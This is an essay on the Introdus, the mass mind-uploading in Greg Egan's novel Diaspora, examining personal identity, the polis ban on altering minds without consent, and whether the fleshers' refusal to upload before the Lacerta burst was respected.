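# The Introdus in Greg Egan's Diaspora as a model of voluntary mass uploading

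## The novel, its three kinds of people and the migration behind them

*Diaspora* is a science fiction novel by the Australian writer Greg Egan, published in London in 1997. Most of the people in it are software. Their ancestors, and in a few cases they themselves, left biological bodies behind in a mass migration that began in the late 21st century. Egan calls this migration the Introdus, a word formed as the opposite of "exodus". The migrants entered communities called polises, each a group of software minds running on shared hardware, with a charter stating the goals and values its members ought to respect. Some people declined to go, and their descendants still have biological bodies when the story opens in 2975. The plot follows Yatima, a software person without parents, through a disaster that kills most of those descendants and then on a search among the stars for its cause.

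The novel grew out of a short story, "Wang's Carpets", which appeared in the anthology *New Legends* in April 1995. Egan lightly reworked it as a chapter. The extract in BingeBooks' *Mammoth Books Presents Wang's Carpets* begins with Paolo Venetti, a member of the Carter-Zimmerman polis, lying in a simulated bath while he waits for the whole polis to be copied a thousand times and sent to other stars. Egan therefore published a late part of his history first, in which life as software was already ordinary. The novel's opening chapter, Egan's *Orphanogenesis* (1997), ran separately in the magazine *Interzone* in September 1997, and an American edition of the book followed in February 1998. Translations into eight languages have appeared since. SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg* lists *Diaspora* as the last of four loosely connected novels, after *Quarantine*, *Permutation City* and *Distress*.

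### What uploading means

Uploading is the transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. No one has done it to a human being. The idea assumes that memories, habits and feelings depend on how brain cells connect and signal to each other, not on what the cells are made of. If that is right, a computer that starts from a detailed enough record of a brain, and applies rules for how each part responds to its inputs, should continue the person's mental life from where the brain stopped.

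Egan had already written a novel about uploading, *Permutation City*. *Books : reviews*, a collection of short reviews on a University of York site, says that in the novel, by the middle of the 21st century, scanners can record a living brain in detail and computers can simulate the result, creating "Copies", people who live in virtual environments. Such a scan might leave the brain intact, in which case two people would share one past. Uploading is called destructive when the process takes the brain apart, as it does in *Diaspora*.

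Any such scheme raises two doubts. The program might behave like the person but feel nothing, or it might be conscious but be somebody else, a successor who remembers the dead person's life. Egan explores the second doubt in his 1990 story "Learning to Be Me", in which everyone carries a jewel in the head that learns to imitate the brain and eventually replaces it. The York reviewer asks whether the switch is death for the original. *Diaspora* dismisses the first doubt by treating software minds as conscious. Its opening chapter follows one from the inside until it can think "I am", and the narrator never hints that the experience might be missing. A reader who rejects that premise, or who thinks the migrants' successors were different people, will see the Introdus as mass death.

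### Fleshers, gleisners and citizens

By 2975 humanity has split into three groups. Fleshers have biological bodies. Gleisners are software minds in humanoid robots. Citizens are software people with full rights in a polis, some uploaded from bodies and others created there. According to Kirkus Reviews (1997), most humans live in the polises, gleisners are a tiny minority, and fleshers are equally rare.

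Yee (2000), in a review of *Diaspora*, divides the fleshers into statics, who have tried to stay close to the ancestral human form, and exuberants, who have used biotechnology to change themselves, sometimes drastically. Some exuberants have added little more than disease resistance or a longer life, while others have bodies made for the sea or the air. The ancestors of the "dream apes" bred out speech and some higher brain functions, apparently to recover an innocence and a closeness to nature that they thought humans had lost.

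Changes on this scale affect how people think, and according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Diaspora*, engineered mutations have left fleshers with trouble communicating across the species. In response, fleshers called Bridgers alter their own minds to form a chain of intermediates, each close enough to the next to be understood. In *Diaspora by Greg Egan*, a reader discussion on the forums of the collaborative science fiction setting Orion's Arm, Rynn (2018) recalls that no flesher is ever more than four people away from the most alien flesher mind. The Bridgers whom Yatima meets live in a rainforest near the ruins of Atlanta.

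Gleisners, like citizens, are software with no biology, but they believe software should live in a body, at the pace of physical events and among solid objects. They take their name from the corporation that designed their robot bodies. Most of them live in the asteroid belt, and Egan implies that they agreed long ago to leave Earth to the fleshers to avoid a conflict.

Citizens run on well-protected hardware. Konishi, the polis where Yatima comes into being, lies two hundred metres beneath the Siberian tundra and has backups across the solar system. Its members meet in "scapes", simulated places where each person appears as an icon of their own design. Most have no gender, and Egan uses the pronouns *ve*, *ver* and *vis* for them. Polises differ widely in character, as fleshers do in body. Konishi's citizens care for mathematics and philosophy, pay little attention to the physical world,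 and regard even simulated touch as a breach of a person's autonomy. Ashton-Laval is known for its art. Carter-Zimmerman exists to study the physical universe. Citizens who come to disagree with their polis's charter can move to a polis with a different one.

Relations between the groups are mostly peaceful but not very warm. Gleisners think the citizens have withdrawn into private worlds, and citizens consider the gleisners' plans to settle other star systems childish, worthy of "bacteria with spaceships". One participant in Rynn's discussion called the statics among the fleshers "luddite". Rynn objected, with some reason, since the people near Atlanta have plants that move aside for anyone carrying the right chemical signal, adjust their crops to the local climate, and say they do not age. The participant then settled on a better description, that fleshers oppose uploading on philosophical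 grounds.

A scene in the opening chapter shows how unguardedly some citizens talk about the fleshers. A crowd of citizens is watching the gleisners use a laser to nudge an asteroid that might otherwise hit Earth in three hundred thousand years. Yatima's friend Inoshiro is thrilled: "One slip of the laser, and the fleshers die in pain!" Another friend, Blanca, points out drily that there would be three hundred millennia in which to try again, and Inoshiro assures the newcomer that citizens would survive in any case because they have backups. Egan writes Inoshiro as a young show-off, so the line doesn't represent Konishi policy, but it is accurate about the difference in risk. An impact that would end flesher life would destroy only some of the citizens' equipment. The scene also qualifies Rynn's description of the fleshers as people who rebuilt their world without help, since the gleisners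 are protecting it.

The York reviewer describes the three groups as getting along more or less harmoniously before the disaster. Another poster in Rynn's discussion remembers a tenser background, in which polises and fleshers keep their communication networks separate because of past "abuses on both sides" and the polises hide their hardware for safety. Both accounts can be true, since the groups are at peace in 2975 partly because they have little to do with each other.

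### Eight hundred to one

In 2975, citizens can also think about 800 times as fast as fleshers. At that speed, a day on Earth lasts a little over two years for a citizen, and a sentence that takes a flesher five seconds to speak lasts more than an hour. Gleisners run at the same speed as fleshers and consider this important.

The polises count time in tau. One tau is a second of experience for a citizen running at full speed, or about 1.25 thousandths of a second outside. The opening chapter is dated 23,387,025,000,000 tau, counted from 1 January 2065, and also gives the conventional date of 15 May 2975. Dividing the tau count by the seconds between those two dates gives an average of about 814 tau per second, close to the usual 800. The York reviewer's "about 1000 times" is looser but has some support in the text, because Inoshiro, speaking in round numbers, equates three hundred thousand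 years with ten thousand teratau (a teratau is a trillion tau), or roughly 1,050 tau per second.

Yatima's first hours show the effect of this difference in speed most clearly. At almost half a million tau old, or about ten minutes by a flesher's clock, the young mind has a vocabulary of ten thousand words and a simple stream of consciousness. While still learning to look around, it finds live pictures from a drone flying towards a pride of lions on the East African savanna. The scene seems frozen, and after a few tau the young mind gives up and moves on.

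Citizens can run at any speed up to the full rate, including flesher speed or slower, or stop altogether until a chosen date or event. The polis term for slowing down is "rushing", because the outside world seems to hurry past a slowed citizen. Citizens of Lokhande polis run so slowly that they can watch continents drift. Yatima and Inoshiro also have to slow down when they borrow abandoned gleisner bodies to visit Atlanta, and two years pass for their friends at home during each day of the visit. They return to Atlanta twenty-one years later with news of the Lacerta burst, the flash of gamma rays that ruins the fleshers' world. For a citizen at full speed, that interval would be almost seventeen thousand years.

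Uploading does not guarantee any of this. The 800-fold speed advantage in *Diaspora* depends on centuries of hardware improvements. In *Permutation City*, the Copies run at about one seventeenth of normal speed, so they fall behind biological people and worry about keeping access to enough computing power.

### What is known of the first Introdus

The Introdus began in the late 21st century, once nanomachines could convert a human brain, piece by piece, into a molecular computer that worked the same way. Egan also uses "Introdus" for the nanomachines themselves and for later migrations. Polis time starts in 2065, which suggests that some software communities were organised enough to share a calendar before most of the migrants arrived. By about 2075, nine centuries before the story opens, Konishi's founders had translated human DNA into code from which new minds could grow, so they were planning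 for children who would never have bodies even at this early stage of the migration.

Hermann, who later joins the voyage to the stars, is the clearest example of a character who went through the original Introdus. Ve would make a poor witness to it, because ve has remade vis personality so often that ve calls verself vis own great-great-grandchild. Ve appears to others as a segmented worm with six human feet, a form borrowed from a drawing by M. C. Escher.

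The opening chapter also contains one picture of the Introdus. The polis library feeds images into Yatima's unfinished mind, including a spacesuited figure on grey and white rock under a black sky and, directly after it, a calm, naked figure disintegrating beneath a grey swarm of nanomachines. Egan seems to be pairing the first uploads with the Moon landings as events every educated citizen would recognise. The word "calm" is his only description there of the migrant's state of mind, and he mentions both pictures as examples of detail that Yatima does not retain.

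The novel contains little else about the Introdus. In Rynn's words, it mentions the Introdus but "never really goes into" it. The story begins after the migration is over, and the book gives no connected account of who went first, what it cost, who controlled the hardware, what governments did, or how families divided over the decision.

Rynn interprets the period of the migration as a catastrophe of climate damage, overpopulation and finally economic collapse, which was set off by the departure of so many people into virtual worlds. On that reading, the later migrants were leaving a society that the earlier ones had helped to break, so their choice was less free than that of the earlier migrants. The evidence is thin. Rynn points to daytime temperatures of 45°C in the forest around Atlanta, an ecosystem that looks heavily engineered, and a plague that had emptied the region before the present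 inhabitants came. But these all describe the Earth some nine hundred years after the migration began, so other disasters could have caused them.

The publisher's description on Apple Books' *Diaspora* page gives a simpler motive: "Most chose immortality". This is sales copy, and it doesn't fully fit the later world, where the fleshers near Atlanta no longer age either. Software would still have an advantage, because a citizen with backups does not face the limit that accidents place on an ageless body. The poster who debated the statics with Rynn estimated that someone who never aged might live fifty ordinary lifetimes, perhaps four thousand years, before dying in an accident, if about 2 per cent of people die that way today. We can only guess whether the migrants of the 2090s reasoned this way, or whether they already had treatments against ageing to compare with uploading.

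*Diaspora* describes the result of a mass migration in much more detail than the choice to migrate. Rynn's impression is that the great majority of citizens and gleisners alive around the year 3000 were born as software. If so, most of them never chose to upload, just as the fleshers of that time, born to families that had stayed behind, never chose to have bodies.

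## How a body becomes a citizen, and what rights a citizen has

The citizens born as software live in a world created by people who let nanomachines take their bodies apart. An upload in *Diaspora* starts when a mass of these machines, each about the size of a virus, enters a flesher's body and begins to dismantle it. In the brain, they also record the state of the tissue while converting it chemically into a crystalline computer that works as the brain did. Orlando Venetti, a Bridger from Atlanta, enters Konishi this way after the Lacerta burst.

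In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) distinguishes three forms of uploading. In destructive uploading, technicians might freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the results into a computer model. In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches to one neuron, learns to imitate it, replaces it and moves on to the next, while the rest of the brain keeps working. Non-destructive uploading would use a scan detailed enough to capture the same information from outside and leave the brain intact, but Chalmers foresaw no near-term technology that could do this.

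Like gradual uploading, the Introdus destroys the brain, and Egan's nanomachines work piece by piece. If each converted piece takes over its job while the neighbouring tissue is still active, a migrant could stay conscious throughout the conversion. If the brain stops and the copy starts later, the Introdus is closer to a very fast version of freezing and slicing. The second reading fits better, because a brain can hardly work as usual while the body around it dissolves, though the idea of converting a brain leaves some room for the first.

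### Whether the migrant survives

Chalmers argues for what Egan assumes, that an upload would be conscious. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons, one at a time, with circuits that have exactly the same inputs and outputs. The person goes on behaving normally and reports no change. Consciousness must then vanish at one replacement, fade over many, or remain throughout. It would be odd if replacing a single neuron ended consciousness. Fading would produce people who had lost, say, their hearing but not their sight, and who sincerely believed nothing was missing. Chalmers therefore thinks it most plausible that consciousness remains. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce what a neuron does, and a reader convinced that consciousness needs biology can still accept that it would vanish or fade.

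A conscious upload might nevertheless be somebody else. Chalmers makes the case with a man named Dave, who is uploaded non-destructively. This leaves two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's possessions and friends, which makes DigiDave a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave lives, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. On this argument, destructive uploading kills a person and creates a digital twin.

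There are two main replies to this problem. A "closest continuer" theory holds that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, which would be BioDave if he exists and DigiDave if he doesn't. The drawback is that Dave's survival then depends on what happens to someone else. Chalmers prefers a reply based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that strict identity is not what matters. On this view, Dave can survive as both beings, much as a person might if surgeons put the two halves of their brain into separate bodies.

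Chalmers argues for survival by imagining that 1 per cent of Dave's brain is replaced with artificial parts each month for a hundred months. It seems wrong to say that any single step kills him, and if none does, the fully artificial Dave at the end is still Dave. Chalmers then shortens the process to hours, minutes and seconds, and finds no point at which the speed alone should kill Dave. Instant uploading is the limit of this series, so by this argument Dave should survive it too. A pessimist can reply that a person survives gradual replacement because of the intermediate stages, just as a ship stays the same ship when its planks are replaced in turn, while a replica built from scratch is a new ship.

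Professional philosophers are divided on whether a person would survive teleportation into new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 38 per cent thought or leaned towards thinking that the person would survive, and 31 per cent that the person would die. Those who tie identity to psychology favoured the survival view by 67 per cent to 22, while those who tie it to biology favoured the death view by 70 per cent to 12. The survey did not cover uploading, but uploading raises much the same problem as teleportation. Chalmers leans towards optimism and would happily upload gradually, but would hesitate before a destructive upload.

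Asking the migrants would not settle whether they survived, because every successful upload would remember being a flesher and report having survived, whichever view is right. Chalmers expects that such reports, from friends and relatives who seem unchanged, would convince most people that gradual uploading is safe. Each wave of migrants could have reassured the next in the same way during the Introdus, though Egan doesn't describe this.

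Even if the upload completely preserved Hermann, the first-wave migrant, vis later personality changes might not have. Chalmers thinks a person can survive a complete redesign of the mind if it happens gradually and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. By that standard, Hermann may still be the person who left a body behind in the 21st century. But ve claims to be vis own great-great-grandchild, which suggests that ve is a different person.

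Egan had taken the same idea further in *Permutation City*, where a Copy named Peer edits his mind until he is a series of people who share very few memories. Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, suggests that Peer may have changed himself so much that he died. Citizens don't die of old age, but one who lives for centuries and can edit vis own mind may not remain the same person.

No one yet has to make this choice, because no one can faithfully emulate even a fly's brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour as well as the behaviour. It reports that researchers had never recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and that the largest human sample mapped down to the connections between cells was about a cubic millimetre, with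 104 of some 16,000 neurons fully checked. Such mapping destroys the tissue, and researchers do it after death. In March 2026 Michael Andregg, head of the start-up Eon Systems, announced an uploaded insect in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), but conceded that it could not form long-term memories. The simulated body could already walk and groom, and according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a simple script in place of the brain would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a model without an individual's memories is generic and doesn't count as an upload. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented the largest brain map so far, covering a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. Such a map counts the connections between neurons but leaves out their exact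 strength and delay (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Stanford has since begun a project to model the human brain from data to be collected over five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible.

### Growing a citizen without parents

Konishi also makes people who have never had a body. The conceptory, the non-sentient software that grows the polis's children, usually follows the wishes of one, two or twenty parents. About once every teratau, or roughly forty years on Earth, it makes an orphan, a citizen with no parents, such as Yatima.

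Each child starts as a mind seed, a string of a billion six-bit fields that takes up 750 megabytes. Six bits are enough for 64 instruction codes. Egan probably borrowed the proportions from biology. Human DNA has about three billion letters, enough for a billion groups of three, and cells read the parts that code for proteins three letters at a time, which allows 64 combinations.

The seed's instructions form about fifteen million small programs called shapers. The first shapers fill a block of memory with overlapping waves of numbers until different regions have different patterns. Copies of the seed in different regions then start reading from different places, much as embryo cells with the same DNA develop into different tissues. The copies build networks, send meaningless pulses through them, and remove junctions where too few pulses arrive together. As the mind develops, it begins requesting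 pictures and words from the polis library and learns by looking for patterns in them.

When Konishi's founders turned human DNA into the first seeds, they reproduced its broad effects without all the biochemistry and lost some human diversity. The conceptory has to explore new variations without endangering the sanity of the children it makes. On its map of the seed, some fields allow only one code, because no other is known to produce a working mind. Other fields offer several codes with known effects on temperament, taste or fine neural structure. In the rest, called indeterminate, it has tried only one code. For each orphan, it picks a thousand indeterminate fields and sets them at random.

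Reliably predicting the result of most untried changes would require running every computation that the growing mind would run, which would create that mind. Orphans therefore take risks that they cannot agree to in advance, and later children benefit because their parents can choose from codes that an orphan has already tested.

The conceptory checks the growing mind after every round of development. Konishi's citizens have programmed it to stop development at the first sign of dysfunction, which permanently ends that mind. The conceptory could try to repair the fault, but a small repair might clash with the rest of the mind, and a thorough one would in effect replace the mind with parts copied from healthy predecessors.

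This power ends when a mind becomes self-aware. On the 5,023rd check, Yatima meets every criterion in the polis's definition of self-awareness. The conceptory halts the "womb", the virtual machine in which Yatima has grown, and gives the new citizen a pair of cryptographic numbers for proving vis identity. It then hands over the womb, which becomes Yatima's exoself, a shell of non-sentient software that only Yatima can reprogram.

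By the time of the test, the orphan already has a name and three friends, and has complained that it would rather play a new game than watch an asteroid. The conceptory could still have terminated it a moment earlier. Egan marks the boundary with a change of pronoun, calling the orphan "it" before the test and "ve" afterwards. One defense of the boundary is that a mind with no idea of itself has no plans for its own future to lose. But the orphan gets bored, frustrated and excited, and anyone who thinks such feelings matter morally would want to protect it sooner. Earlier protection would give Konishi's conceptory less time to catch faults, and more damaged minds would become citizens whom no one may repair.

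### The ban on intervention

In Konishi, no one can alter a citizen's mind without that citizen's consent. The polis's software makes such intervention impossible, so the rule doesn't depend on custom or a court. At worst, a citizen who goes mad may spend teratau in confusion and pain, too damaged to authorise help or even to choose death. At full speed, a teratau is about 32,000 years of experience.

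The rule makes most sense as a defence against editing, because software is easy to rewrite. Anyone with the authority to rewrite the insane would also need the authority to decide who is insane. A polis that mistook dissent for illness could rewrite the dissenters so that none of them remembered objecting. Konishi prevents this by giving no one the means to rewrite another citizen. But the rule also leaves untreated those who are too confused to accept help, and they have hardly any autonomy left to protect. Hospitals face a similar problem with unconscious patients, and treat them on the assumption that they would agree.

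Backups don't solve the problem either. Overwriting the mad citizen with an earlier version would be an intervention, and starting the earlier version alongside would create a second, healthy person but leave the first one suffering. A citizen might be able to prepare by programming the exoself to act if vis mind ever failed. Egan's account of exoselves doesn't rule this out, but it wouldn't help a new citizen who broke down before thinking of it.

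Inoshiro's case is harder to judge because ve is neither confused nor in pain. Traumatised after most of the fleshers die in the Lacerta burst, ve installs an outlook, a self-reinforcing package of values and beliefs, and no longer cares about the physical world. Yatima discovers this and tries to persuade ver to move to Carter-Zimmerman, the polis that studies the physical universe. Inoshiro refuses, which the outlook more or less guarantees.

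Nothing has gone wrong under Konishi's rule, since Inoshiro made the change verself and Yatima may only argue. But the outlook has altered the mind that now consents to keeping it. Inoshiro, while grieving, made the decision for every later version of verself, and none of them is likely to want it reversed. Farnell's article opens with a passage from *Permutation City* in which a woman wonders whether a man who rebuilt himself became strong enough to go on or simply died, and Yatima could ask the same about Inoshiro.

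It would still be dangerous to let friends remove an outlook because they preferred the earlier person. People with bodies also take drugs for grief, or join religious orders that change what they care about, and we don't usually let their friends reverse it. Not all outlooks are so drastic, either. On the later voyage from Carter-Zimmerman, a group called the Star Puppies stay awake between the stars and use outlooks to keep themselves joyful and sane. Konishi's rule doesn't require a time limit, but one might have helped Inoshiro, since an outlook that switched itself off would have given ver a chance to decide again without it.

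The thousand copies of Carter-Zimmerman test a different part of the rule, because copying the polis also copies everyone running on it, including volunteers from elsewhere. In the BingeBooks extract, "Wang's Carpets" opens with "Waiting to be cloned one thousand times", which suggests that Paolo expects to wake up on every ship. The closest-continuer theory doesn't support that expectation, because none of the thousand is closer to him than the rest. The Parfit-style reply fits better, since on that view he can survive as all of them.

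If Carter-Zimmerman follows the same rule as Konishi, each copy is a citizen from the start, and no copy may edit or delete another. Copying the whole polis also avoids much of the quarrel between BioDave and DigiDave over friends and belongings, because each Paolo has copies of his friends and belongings. But each copy remembers agreeing to a lottery, in which one might reach an interesting planet and another might find nothing or be destroyed on the way. By then each has experiences that the others lack, so the death of one Paolo is a real death even if the other 999 are alive. Farnell points out that the Copies in *Permutation City* become "irreversibly different people" in this way.

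### What charters and the freedom to leave protect

Citizens can change polis, so those who dislike their charter can leave instead of having to win over the majority. Yatima moves from Konishi to Carter-Zimmerman after the Lacerta burst, having decided that Konishi pays too little attention to a dangerous universe. Karpal, the gleisner astronomer who first detects the collapse behind the burst, gives up his robot body and moves there too. This freedom allows polises with very different values to exist side by side.

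Moving to another polis helps only those who are able to leave and want to. The mad citizen cannot ask to go, and Inoshiro no longer sees a reason to. Moving may also change a person's rights. Egan describes the ban on intervention as part of Konishi's design, and many other polises assemble new citizens from standard parts instead of growing them, so their rules about damaged minds could also differ.

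A charter offers little protection against a failure in the polis itself. The operating system that keeps other software away from Yatima's exoself also runs the exoself, so Yatima depends on that system working as its designers intended. The opening chapter mentions no court or outside inspector a citizen could appeal to if the system failed.

Someone who regrets uploading has even fewer choices. A former flesher can change polis, run at flesher speed, or borrow a robot body as Yatima and Inoshiro did in Atlanta. None of these restores the original body, which the nanomachines took apart.

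## The fleshers who stay, and the offer they refuse

The fleshers of 2975 can still change their minds and become citizens, so staying is less final than leaving as long as Earth remains safe to live on.

The gleisners and the polis citizens leave most of Earth's surface to the fleshers. The gleisners keep to space under their old agreement, and the polises hardly need land. A later copy of Carter-Zimmerman, with its whole population, is about ten centimetres long. The border isn't strict, since Konishi's hardware lies under Siberia and polis drones fly over Africa. The citizens rarely interfere, but they can watch the fleshers far more easily than the fleshers can watch them.

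### The Bridgers of Atlanta

On his website, Egan describes the Atlanta enclave as "thriving". Its founders came from Turin three centuries before Yatima and Inoshiro's first visit. Liana Zabini and her partner, Orlando Venetti, welcome the two visitors. Liana explains the founders' plan in a speech that Rupert Cocke quotes at length in his newsletter, Sharpen Your Axe.

Liana says flesher populations have made thousands of changes to their genes since the Introdus. Many were practical, such as the new lungs and reflexes people need to live in the ocean. Others altered language, perception and thought. Some exuberants now understand genetics or meteorology as intuitively as a static understands a rock, and others rewired their brains just to see what would happen. Liana says "We're losing each other," because some communities now cannot understand each other even with translation software.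 They divide the world into different categories and care about different things.

The Bridgers start from the ancestral brain and make small changes in every generation. They spread their children across the full range of a mental trait, whereas other exuberants have often moved a whole population to one extreme. The children therefore differ from their parents and increasingly from each other. Each person can talk easily with a circle of others, and the circles overlap, so two Bridgers who barely understand each other can communicate through at most four intermediaries.

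Rynn remembered that limit as applying to every flesher on Earth, but Liana claims it only for Bridgers. Reaching the most remote exuberants takes longer, and another character warns that doing so is "not a party trick" they can perform at a moment's notice. The Bridgers built their system for a slow problem, and it would be much less useful in an emergency.

The Bridgers redesign their children's brains, so they don't oppose technology. Liana objects to changes that cut people off from one another, and a Bridger could object to uploading for the same reason. Friends who upload can slow down to talk, but they would give up weeks of their new life for every hour of conversation.

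### Four days' warning

Twenty-one years after the first visit, the gleisner astronomer Karpal is watching Lac G-1, a pair of neutron stars (the collapsed cores of dead stars) in the constellation Lacerta. As the two stars orbit each other, they lose energy through gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, and slowly spiral together. Astronomers expected the pair to last another seven million years. But Karpal's detector on the Moon shows irregularities in the orbit, and he works out that the stars are colliding and that a flash of gamma rays will reach Earth within about four days.

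Yatima and Inoshiro return to Atlanta in their borrowed robot bodies and address a conference of fleshers. They urge everyone to upload, or at least to take shelter. A static diplomat stirs up fear that the visitors have come to trick or force people into an Introdus. Many fleshers reject the advice, and others don't grasp the urgency in time. Kirkus Reviews describes them as deciding to "struggle on regardless".

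The burst arrives shortly after the conference. It wrecks the atmosphere and causes a mass extinction, but the gleisners and polises survive because their hardware can withstand cosmic radiation. Liana dies. Orlando is fatally injured in the storm that follows, according to Reboil's *Diaspora (novel)*, a page of notes on the book. Over the next few years, Yatima and others search for survivors, who face suffocation, starvation or poisoning, and offer to upload them. Kirkus Reviews mentions only Orlando being saved, but Egan writes in his summary that "some lives" are saved. His summary is the better authority and fits the later rescues.

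Four days for the fleshers is 3,200 days, or about 8.8 years, for polis citizens running 800 times faster. The citizens could have spent years debating what to offer, rehearsing the case for it and studying possible objections, while the fleshers would have had less than a week.

But faster thinking doesn't speed up physical work such as digging shelters and moving food. Yatima and Inoshiro also have to give up their speed to talk to anyone in Atlanta. The imbalance could even make a sensible flesher more suspicious, because someone whose opponents have had years to prepare may lose an argument without being wrong.

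### Consent under threat

The threat of death does not by itself make consent invalid. A patient with a burst appendix agrees to surgery because the alternative is death, and we don't think the surgeon has coerced them. Likewise, the citizens' offer doesn't coerce the fleshers, as long as the citizens didn't create the danger. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Diaspora* calls nature the novel's "sole antagonist", and on that view the offer to upload is a rescue.

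The citizens influenced how few choices the fleshers had left. Nobody could have built sealed habitats for a whole population in four days, but the polises and fleshers together might have built some over the preceding centuries. A flesher who refused to upload might have accepted such a habitat.

The fleshers also had little chance to think. By contrast, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, propose safeguards for choosing the first person to upload. They want volunteers to go through a training period, partly so that people with doubts can withdraw. They would exclude the researchers and their relatives, who might feel pressure to take part. They also worry that someone might regret uploading and be unable to undo it, and they admit that no one could list all the risks in advance.

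In Atlanta, a long training period was impossible, and almost everyone would have had family facing the same decision. But Feygin and colleagues meant their standards for a volunteer who can change their mind and go home safely. If the polises had insisted on them in the emergency, they could not have rescued anyone by uploading. It seems more reasonable to ask whether the fleshers understood the main facts and could say no without punishment.

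The fleshers who refused had some grounds for distrust. Earlier abuses on both sides had led the polises and fleshers to separate their networks, and the polises hid their hardware. Most fleshers presumably could not check the evidence for the burst, which came from a gleisner's instrument on the Moon. The warning came from two software people in borrowed bodies, whom the fleshers of Atlanta had met only once before. The uploading these visitors recommended would destroy a flesher's body, and nobody could try it first.

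The diplomat's theory had weaknesses too. The polises had no obvious need for more citizens or for the fleshers' land, and a lie about the burst would have been exposed within a week. Yatima and Inoshiro also recommended shelter, which would be odd if they only wanted people to upload. Refusing to upload was much easier to defend than refusing shelter, because sheltering from a false alarm would have meant a few uncomfortable days. Even someone who thought the warning was probably false had good reason to take cover.

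The fleshers seem to have refused for different reasons. Egan's summary mentions "suspicion and disbelief", while *Recovered Writing* (Ellis, 2014), an essay Ellis wrote as a master's student in 2007, describes "derision and revulsion". Someone revolted by uploading has a reason to refuse it even when the alternative is death. But a flesher who thought the burst was a hoax was comparing life as software with an ordinary life in Atlanta, and might have answered differently if convinced. Respecting that person's refusal means accepting it even though they didn't believe they were choosing between uploading and death.

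None of this would have justified force. Egan's summary, Ellis's essay and the Kirkus review mention no citizen who proposes uploading the healthy fleshers against their will, but they are too brief to rule out that someone in the novel does. The diplomat's accusation is not evidence of such a plan.

### What Orlando agreed to

Orlando's case is harder. *Self and Skin*, a chapter on virtuality in the 2013 book *Singularities*, quotes the passage describing his upload. Nanomachines sweep through his body, shutting down nerves and sealing blood vessels to reduce the shock. They gather in a grey mask over his face, bore through his skull and record the properties of his synapses, the connections between brain cells. Inoshiro then picks up a crystal sphere containing "a snapshot of everything Orlando had been".

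The word "snapshot" suggests that Orlando's mind stops while the machines work and starts again later in Konishi.

It is unclear what, if anything, Orlando agreed to. No one asks for his consent in the quoted passage, and Reboil's notes describe Yatima as killing and scanning him without mentioning whether he agreed. Ellis writes that the citizens took in a few dying people "without their permission" but doesn't name them.

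If he was conscious and said yes, he was like the patient with the burst appendix. If he was unconscious and had never expressed a view, his rescuers could have assumed, as doctors do in an emergency, that he would rather live. But if he had already refused, they overrode his refusal by uploading him. Konishi's ban on altering a mind without consent wouldn't have protected him, since he became a citizen only after the upload.

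The best argument for uploading Orlando even then is that death is irreversible, while as a citizen he could still choose to die. But the same argument would have justified uploading everyone in Atlanta by force before the burst, which was what the diplomat feared. A rescuer would also need a reason to think that Orlando had changed his mind, or that he had never meant his refusal to cover this situation.

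Orlando's later life doesn't settle the matter. He has a son, Paolo, and joins the voyage to the stars, where he uses the Bridgers' method to talk to an alien, making a chain of copies of himself, each slightly different from the last. He may well have been glad to be alive. But later approval is not consent, and a reader who thinks uploading creates a new person will say that Orlando died and that the person who was glad is someone else.

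### Whether Egan is fair to the fleshers

Egan can be read as defending the right to refuse, even when people die as a result. In Burnham and Raven's *Roundtable on Greg Egan* (2012), the critic Russell Letson argues that the ability to choose what to become is central to Egan's idea of a sentient being. He notes that some of Egan's characters change beyond recognition, while others choose to stay closer to their species' roots. Letson is discussing posthuman characters in general, but his point fits the fleshers well. Yatima and Inoshiro warn them and argue with them, but accept that they may say no.

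One reply is that leaving people alone can also be a sign of indifference, and it took very little effort from the citizens. Ellis's claim about the dying is a more direct problem. If he is right, the rescuers respected a healthy person's refusal but were prepared to act without a dying person's agreement. That rule might be defensible, but it doesn't give people an absolute right to refuse.

A less sympathetic reader could object that Egan treats the fleshers unfairly. He makes them wrong about the burst, gives their distrust a paranoid spokesman and kills most of them, while the software people are right about the danger and built to survive it. In a 1998 interview with Marisa O'Keeffe, republished on his website with Farr's *Piffle interview* (1997), Egan said he wanted being software to seem ordinary and having a body to seem "very strange and limiting".

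Egan told Carlos Pavón the same year that a novelist doesn't have to present every attitude to a subject in one book, and that readers who want opposing views can find them elsewhere. One example is a Ken Liu story, discussed in Strange Horizons, whose narrator opposes uploading and belongs to a community that thinks the uploaders are abandoning the world.

The novel also has a better defence than a writer's right to take sides. Kara.Reviews points out that its characters argue about the merits of flesh and software and the dangers of solipsism, which here means withdrawing into a private world. Egan told Pavón that he saw dangerous extremes in both directions. Being wrong about an astronomical event doesn't make the fleshers wrong about how to live, and Atlanta was doing well until the burst.

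Still, Egan chose the disaster, so the burst cannot show that the fleshers' reasons for staying were bad. If he had written a software fault that spread through the polises and left every flesher unharmed, the migrants would have looked reckless. The burst does show that bodies are vulnerable to radiation and that it is useful to have people living in more than one form.

On a third reading, the polises are to blame for neglect. They had satellites, long experience and enormous amounts of time to think, and they had protected their own hardware against radiation. Yet when the emergency came, they had to rely on two young citizens who had last visited Atlanta twenty-one years earlier. LoPilato's *In Praise of the Info Dump* adds that many of Yatima's fellow citizens respond to the extinction by reprogramming themselves to value only pleasure and private pursuits. Yatima leaves Konishi partly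 out of dismay at this.

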